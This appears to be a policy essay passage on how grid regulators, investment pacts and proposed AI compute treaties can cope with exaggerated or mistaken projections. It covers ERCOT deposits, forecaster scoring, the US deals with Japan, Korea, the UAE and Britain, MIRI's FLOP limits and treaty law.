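ERCOT excluded about 61 percent of the power requested. The deposit can't explain all of that, because Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) shows that projects in the second category also needed evidence of control over a site and a notarized statement. Excluded projects can wait for a later batch, so some of them may be real projects that are moving slowly. The three categories also add up to more than the whole July queue, and ERCOT warned that the numbers would change, as KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported. The remaining projects still requested more than twice the grid's record demand.

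The formula helps explain why a deposit might not remove more of them. Texas pays developers nothing for a high claim, so a and b are zero and p is k divided by g. Suppose a reserved megawatt is worth $20,000 to a developer, because he can sell a site with a place in the queue for more. If he forfeits $50,000 for each megawatt he doesn't use, he will keep adding megawatts until there is a 40 percent chance that the last one will go unused. If he forfeits only $10,000, he should ask for as much as he can get.

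The Public Utility Commission of Texas softened its wider rules on deposits before adopting them. Under the March 2026 draft, described in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, if a developer withdrew or missed its deadlines by more than six months, the utility would have covered its costs from the deposit and returned only 20 percent of the rest. To get a full refund, a developer would have had to use the contracted amount of power for five years. In September the commission extended the deadlines and dropped a separate non-refundable fee (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A project can now run up to 24 months late before the utility has to report its capacity as unused, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The utility then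 takes what the developer owes and returns the remainder.

Suppose a developer deposits $50 million to reserve a gigawatt and abandons the project after the utility has spent $10 million. He would have lost $42 million under the draft rule, before counting the fee, but loses only $10 million under the final rule. At $20,000 per reserved megawatt, his place in the queue was worth $20 million, so only the draft would have deterred him. Neither version would deter a developer who sincerely overestimates the project's chances.

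Texas is also checking developers' claims directly. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. ERCOT asks developers for leases, deeds and permits, and will remove a project from Batch Zero if it finds the developer's notarized statement materially false (Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes the procedure). The findings are due on December 10. But outsiders may not be able to compare individual claims with what developers build. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six had agreed by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

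A standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November would come closer to Weitzman's g. National Law Review reports that the contract would set a minimum bill based on the power the customer contracted for. A data center that contracted for a gigawatt and used half of it could owe money for power it never drew, and the charge would grow with the size of the exaggeration.

### Paying outsiders, and keeping score

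Independent forecasters don't gain from a high or low figure as the parties do, and an agreement could pay them for accuracy. One common method charges a forecaster the square of the difference between her stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a data center will open on time. If she reports 70 percent, her expected charge is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90 or 50 percent, it rises to 0.25, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

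A tournament that pays only the winner gives forecasters a reason to take extreme positions, because in a field of a hundred, someone with sensible figures will usually finish behind someone who took an extreme position and got lucky. It is safer to pay every forecaster according to her own score. Forecasters must also have no stake in the outcome, because someone who owns shares in the developer has a reason to misreport.

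Payment makes forecasters more candid and perhaps more careful, but it doesn't give them information that only the companies have. The experts whose forecasts for a programming test proved far too low had no obvious reason to misstate their views. Forecasters working for an agreement would need access to contracts and grid applications. They would also have to wait until 2029 to be paid for a 2029 forecast, unless they forecast nearer events instead, such as whether a site will have a roof by June.

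Negotiators can also weight a party's projections by how accurate its past ones were. Suppose a government's projections have typically been off by 30 percent, and those of independent forecasters by 15 percent. If the errors are unrelated and neither group consistently projects too high or too low, the best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each error, which gives the government 20 percent and the forecasters 80 percent. If the government projects 5 million H100-equivalents and the forecasters 3 million, the combined figure is 3.4 million.

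The government can then exaggerate to offset its low weight, as the speaker in the cheap-talk model did when the listener corrected for his bias. To raise the combined figure by 100,000, it has to add 500,000 to its own. Exaggerating worsens its record and lowers its weight in the next round. The strength of this deterrent depends on how many rounds the government expects and how much each one matters. A government could also report small things accurately for years, then exaggerate once when the largest allowance is at stake.

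Short records are also poor guides to the size and direction of future errors. An estimate of a party's typical error based on five past projections is uncertain by about a third. An analyst who expected Amazon to exceed its guidance by 30 percent again in 2026 would have projected $260 billion from its plan of about $200 billion, but by July Amazon had raised the plan only to $220 billion. Meta's guidance has sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. Using the record to widen the range around a party's figure would be safer than using it to change the figure.

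### Who would collect the fine

Texas can keep a developer's deposit, and Ofgem can cut a network company's income. No authority can impose such penalties on the United States or China without their consent. Some trade agreements include financial penalties, but each government ultimately decides whether to pay.

A deduction from a party's future allowance penalizes it only if it stays in the agreement. Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its emissions limit would have had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada was well above its limit, and in December 2011 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

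Each government could fine its own companies for missing the projections they gave under the agreement. It has courts, and it can demand documents that a foreign inspector would never see. But if a government's allowance grows with its companies' projections, it gains when they exaggerate and so has less reason to fine them. The other side could ask to see the law and the first few fines before relying on this enforcement.

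States can also post collateral in advance, for example by depositing money with a neutral bank that releases it when inspectors confirm the outcome. This avoids having to collect penalties later, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a projection was close enough. The deposit would also have to exceed what each state gains from misleading the other, and no one can calculate how much it is worth to be seen as ahead in AI.

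Countries can trade in installments without a bank. If one country promises inspections in return for chips, the seller can ship a tenth of the chips each quarter and stop if the buyer misses a date. The seller can lose at most one shipment, as long as inspectors can tell within the quarter whether the buyer has done its part. But the seller decides whether the buyer has complied, and it may call an honest delay a breach because it no longer wants to sell. The buyer can protect itself by admitting inspectors to only a few more sites with each shipment.

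## Writing agreements that survive wrong projections

If nobody can collect a fine for a bad projection, the people drafting an agreement can still limit the damage that one does. Four recent deals between the United States and its partners include pledges about AI or other advanced technology, and they handle the risk very differently:

| Partner | Sum | Who picks the projects | Schedule | If the partner falls short | Legal status |
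|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $550 billion | The US president | Invest by January 19, 2029 | Lower returns, and possibly higher tariffs | Not binding |
| South Korea | $350 billion | The US president | Announce by January 2029; pay at most $20 billion a year | Lower returns, and possibly higher tariffs | Not binding |
| United Arab Emirates | American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home | Emirati investors, while Washington licenses the chips | First 200 megawatts of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi due in 2026 | Washington can withhold chips | A framework announced in fact sheets |
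| United Kingdom | None in the text; companies separately pledged £31 billion | The companies | None for the money | Nothing | Not binding |

### Japan and South Korea

Japan made its pledge in return for lower American tariffs. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in September 2025, the American president selects projects that an American committee recommends, and Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. Japan may refuse, but it then receives only repayments of principal, without interest, until the United States has collected an extra amount equal to what Japan declined to pay. The president may also raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

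These penalties apply when Japan refuses a project, but not if the projects total less than $550 billion because Washington picked too few. The $550 billion figure appears only in the preamble, and a slide from JBIC (2026), the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation, describes it as a maximum. The figure could therefore be badly wrong without anyone breaking the terms.

It may well turn out wrong. By late October 2026, the two governments had announced seven projects worth up to about $130 billion, according to a news report on a Japanese finance ministry paper (春夏冬 2026, *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*). Lenders had approved about $11 billion in loans by the end of September, about a third of the way through the pledge period. Japan had therefore delivered 24 percent of its pledge measured by announced projects, but 2 percent measured by approved loans. The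 news agency Jiji Press must have been counting announcements when it reported in November that Japan's progress was more than 20 percent.

Even some of the announced amounts are maximums. The $130 billion counts $21 billion for two chip factories in New York, but Jiji Press' *U.S. Chip Project Significant for Japan-U.S. AI Edge* reported that Japan is financing the first one, which costs about $10 billion. Since September, lenders have raised their financing for power plants in Pennsylvania and Texas by about $4 billion, according to Trend's *Citi expands syndicated financing for US gas-fired power projects to $8.58B*. That would bring total lending to roughly $15 billion. To reach $550 billion on time, lenders would have had to approve about $19.5 billion a month from October 2026, more than twenty times their previous pace.

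The pledge has also had costs inside Japan. The government let JBIC lend up to ¥21.5 trillion over two budget years, so that the bank and a state insurer could support about $400 billion of projects at once. For the next year, JBIC asked for another ¥10 trillion, and for ¥378 billion of public capital because the law limits its lending to 11 times its capital. Since the loans were moving slowly, the finance ministry asked in October whether JBIC should plan for less. JBIC can't easily answer, because the US government picks the projects. If they don't go ahead, Japan will have tied up the capital for nothing.

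South Korea negotiated a safeguard that Japan lacks. Under the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), Korea does not have to fund more than $20 billion in any calendar year. It may also ask to change the amount or timing if the payments threaten to destabilize its currency, and the United States has promised to consider such requests in good faith. Of the $350 billion Korea pledged, $150 billion is for shipbuilding. The other $200 billion would take ten years to pay even at the maximum rate. But Korea must announce all its projects during Trump's term, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026). It could therefore meet that deadline with most of the money unpaid.

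Sources disagree about whether the Korean deal is binding. KEI says it isn't and that the threat of tariffs enforces it, while CNA's *South Korea unveils major energy investment plans in US* describes the annual cap as part of a legally binding agreement. They may be describing different documents. JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026) reported that Korea's parliament passed a law in March 2026 that set up a corporation to make the investments, with the same annual cap on direct funding.

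Korea announced no projects until September 30, 2026. In *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*, Osterberg suggests that this was because Korea was setting up new institutions and because the memorandum's term "U.S. ownership" could mean public or private ownership. He argues that Korea's slower approach signals a more lasting commitment. His institute is a registered agent of a Korean state body, so it has an interest in presenting the delay favorably.

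The first project is a $22.3 billion gas-fired power plant in Texas, which should reach full capacity in 2032, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump presented two more projects as firm, including up to $120 billion for eight nuclear reactors. Korea's industry minister said both still needed commercial assessments and further negotiations, according to Việt Nam News' *South Korea kicks off US investment plan with $22.3 billion Texas power project*. On the same day, Korea had committed $22 billion by the minister's account and more than $142 billion by Trump's, and had paid $2.4 billion.

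### The Emirates and Britain

The Emirati deal needs no projection because it ties one measurable quantity to another. In May 2025 the White House announced that the Emirates would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as the ones they build at home. If the Emirates build only one of the five planned gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, they owe only one gigawatt in the United States.

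Washington also releases the chips in batches, so it will have sent few if the deal fails early. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the 2.1 kilowatts per chip that Epoch AI used for Abilene, these would draw about 74 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of the planned campus's power.

The word "finance" is the weak point, because an Emirati fund could buy a minority stake in a data center that an American developer would have built anyway and count the whole site as its contribution. The parties would also have to decide whether "as powerful" refers to watts or computing power, since one site can have several times the computing power of another with the same wattage.

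Britain's deal contains much less that can be enforced. The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 covers cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and the two governments made its start depend on progress towards a wider trade agreement. Washington was dissatisfied with that progress and suspended talks on the deal in December 2025. The deal gave Britain no remedy when companies' plans slipped, as they did at Loughton.

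### What three years do to a growth forecast

None of these deals sets a limit for a future year. An agreement on computing capacity might, and a limit based on a growth forecast is fragile because yearly errors multiply. Suppose negotiators in 2026 expect each country's need for computing capacity to triple every year. They set the limit for 2029 at 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times today's level:

| Actual growth per year | Need after three years | Limit as a share of need |
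|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 times today's level | 338% |
| Threefold | 27 times | 100% |
| Fivefold | 125 times | 22% |

If growth is twofold, the limit doesn't constrain any country. If it is fivefold, the limit allows each country only 22 percent of what it wants, which gives each a strong reason to cheat or leave. A tight limit is reasonable if the parties wanted restraint, but this would be a degree of restraint that none of them chose.

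The choice of unit alone could cause errors of this kind. If Epoch AI's trends for the largest data centers continued for three years, the record for computing capacity would grow 35-fold and the record for power 12-fold. A limit of 27 times today's level would be somewhat too tight if it were set in H100-equivalents, but too loose if it were set in gigawatts, at more than twice the projected record.

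### Clauses that depend less on the forecast

Drafters have several ways to make a limit or promise less dependent on a projection. Each requires inspectors to verify something, and a party can game each of them:

| Clause | What inspectors must verify | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit tied to measured levels | Last year's capacity | Buy chips it doesn't need, to raise its next limit |
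| Limit on a physical quantity, fixed without a forecast | The quantity itself, such as chips, megawatts or training FLOP | Improve whatever the limit leaves out |
| Range of limits | The index that selects the limit | Push the index across a boundary |
| Staged release | Each milestone | Negotiate easy milestones; the paying side can deny that a real one was met |
| Scheduled review | What has changed since the last review | Hold back results until the review is over, or block any change |
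| Snapback, which restores a penalty after a breach | The breach | Accuse the other side falsely, or use the threat in another dispute |
| Duty triggered by an event | That the event has happened | Stay just below the trigger, or hide the event |

Tying the limit to measured levels corrects for a forecast that is too high but not for one that is too low. Suppose each country may have up to three times its measured capacity of the year before. If its capacity only doubles each year, its limit in the third year is 12 times today's level, much closer to the 8 it needs than the fixed limit of 27. But if a country wants to grow fivefold each year, the rule holds it to 3 times today's level in the first year, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. These are the same as the fixed limits, because each year's limit also holds down the capacity used to calculate the next.

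The rule also encourages countries to add chips they don't need, since each chip added this year raises next year's limit by three. Negotiators can avoid this by basing the limit on a measure that no single party controls, such as worldwide sales of AI chips. They could also cap each country at some multiple of its rival's capacity, but then both could expand rapidly together without breaking the rule.

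A range depends less on an accurate forecast because negotiators agree in advance on limits for several outcomes. They might allow 10 times today's level if worldwide sales grow less than 12-fold by 2029, 27 times if they grow 12- to 60-fold, and 60 times if they grow more. A country then gains a lot from a small change in sales near a boundary. If sales have grown 11.9-fold, a few extra orders would nearly triple its limit. A formula that raises the limit smoothly with sales removes the jump, though the parties would still have to agree on who counts the sales.

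Japan's lenders have handled the uncertainty by releasing money in stages. In May 2026 they committed about $2.2 billion to three projects that will cost $36 billion, with further loans to follow as the projects advance, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment* (2026). By the end of September, they had approved about $6.4 billion for the three. If a project stops, the lenders lose only what they have paid out. Staged release works well for money and chips, which one side can hold back, but badly for secrets, because a country can't take back what an inspector has already learned.

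The value of a scheduled review depends on what happens if the parties can't agree. If the old limit stays in force, whoever benefits from it has reason to block any change, and if the limit lapses, whoever dislikes it has the same reason. A formula that applies automatically unless both parties choose something else gives them less reason to stall, because deadlock no longer produces the result that one of them wanted.

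The best-known snapback comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A party that alleged a serious breach could notify the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could veto their return, because it required no vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

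Japan faces a tariff snapback with fewer checks on the party alleging a breach. Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025) quoted Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not keep to the terms. According to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*, the commerce secretary both chairs the committee that recommends projects and monitors whether Japan is implementing the deal. KEI warns that Washington could use the same threat against Korea over other matters, such as the cost of American troops.

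A court can also weaken a snapback. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and his administration turned to other tariff laws to keep its leverage. The threat of those tariffs seems to have been enough to keep Japan committed. After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan to Keep Investment, Loan Commitment to U.S* reported that Japan would honor its pledge because the president could still raise tariffs by executive order.

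An agreement can avoid guessing a date by tying a duty to an observed event. The period for Japan's duty to pay, for example, begins when Japan learns that the president has selected a project. In an AI agreement, inspections could begin when any party's operating capacity passes 10 gigawatts, whether that happens in 2027 or 2031. The other side must be able to see the trigger. Satellites can show a campus of several gigawatts, but a developer could keep a model's test score secret for months, or get a lower score by testing the model in an unfavorable setup.

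### A limit without a forecast

MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a limit that doesn't depend on how many chips anyone will have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. The ban would already cover training runs as large as DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

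*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows what such a limit needs in practice. It counts FLOP as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the developer's own format, whichever is higher, so developers can't reduce their count by changing number formats. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. At the 40 percent use assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but need about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster that small could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but would take years to break the ban unless they secretly linked many such clusters.

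The limit still relies on an implicit forecast of how efficiently developers will use each FLOP. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP today. To hold capability at today's level, the limit would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

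Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. But inspectors would find it much harder to verify what researchers are thinking about than where chips are. The draft treaty would also let the head of its agency change the FLOP limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. Because better algorithms let developers do more within a fixed FLOP limit, reviewers would at least know that they should probably lower it.

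The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to FLOP limits more generally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between training FLOP and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so current thresholds are likely to fail. Developers can improve a model without a larger training run by using better data or letting it compute for longer when it answers. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is more favorable but recommends using FLOP as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination. This is much closer to MIRI's monitored range than to its outright ban.

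MIRI's proposal would also be politically difficult because, as MIRI acknowledges, the United States would give up its technological lead. Governments that don't share MIRI's view of the danger have little reason to accept a limit their companies have already exceeded. A higher limit would be easier to accept and would not require projecting anyone's computing capacity.

### What treaty law offers when a forecast fails

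If a government signs a treaty because of a forecast and the forecast fails, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers three possible grounds for release, all of them narrow. None applies to the Japanese and British memoranda, because they aren't binding.

Under Article 48, a state can invoke an error about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when it concluded the treaty, if that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. A wrong forecast for 2029 doesn't fit this rule, because it isn't about something that existed at the time. If a country declared two million chips and had only one million, the other parties would have a better case. Even then, a state loses the argument if it contributed to the error or if the circumstances should have warned it. Anyone negotiating over AI figures today has had plenty of warning that they may be wrong. In 1962 the International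 Court of Justice rejected Thailand's claim that an error in a map freed it from a border with Cambodia, partly because Thai officials had seen the map and could have checked it.

Article 49 covers fraud, where one negotiating state induces another to sign by deceiving it. Publishing a projection that the government didn't believe might qualify, since it would misrepresent the government's expectations when the treaty was signed. The other state would need internal documents to prove this, like those prosecutors use against companies, but it has no power to demand them. The Court has never annulled a treaty on this ground.

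Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, seems to fit a failed forecast best. But a state can use it only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary invoked it in a dispute with Slovakia over Danube dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build in 1977. It cited the end of communism, the project's declining profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law.

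In its 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the Court rejected all of these arguments. It accepted that the project might have looked less profitable in 1992 than in 1977, but did not think the decline was large enough to transform the parties' obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty's articles would have allowed the parties to take it into account. The Court concluded that states should be able to use this ground only in exceptional cases.

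On this reading, fivefold growth in computing would probably not release a country from the treaty if it had expected threefold growth. Forecasters already disagree by more than the gap between those figures, so the country could hardly call the result unforeseen. A review clause would weaken its case further, because the other parties could reply that the treaty already provided a way to adjust. Drafters who include a review clause should therefore make sure a review can change the limit.

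A dispute between the United States and China might never reach a court. China has joined the Vienna Convention, and the United States, which hasn't, accepts many of its rules as customary law. Neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so both would have to agree to bring the dispute there.

A country is more likely to leave through a withdrawal clause. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed if extraordinary events had jeopardized a party's supreme interests. If the computing capacity of the largest AI site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow by about 80 percent during a six-month notice period. A treaty could require a departing country to keep admitting inspectors until its notice expires, so that the others could at least see what it was building.
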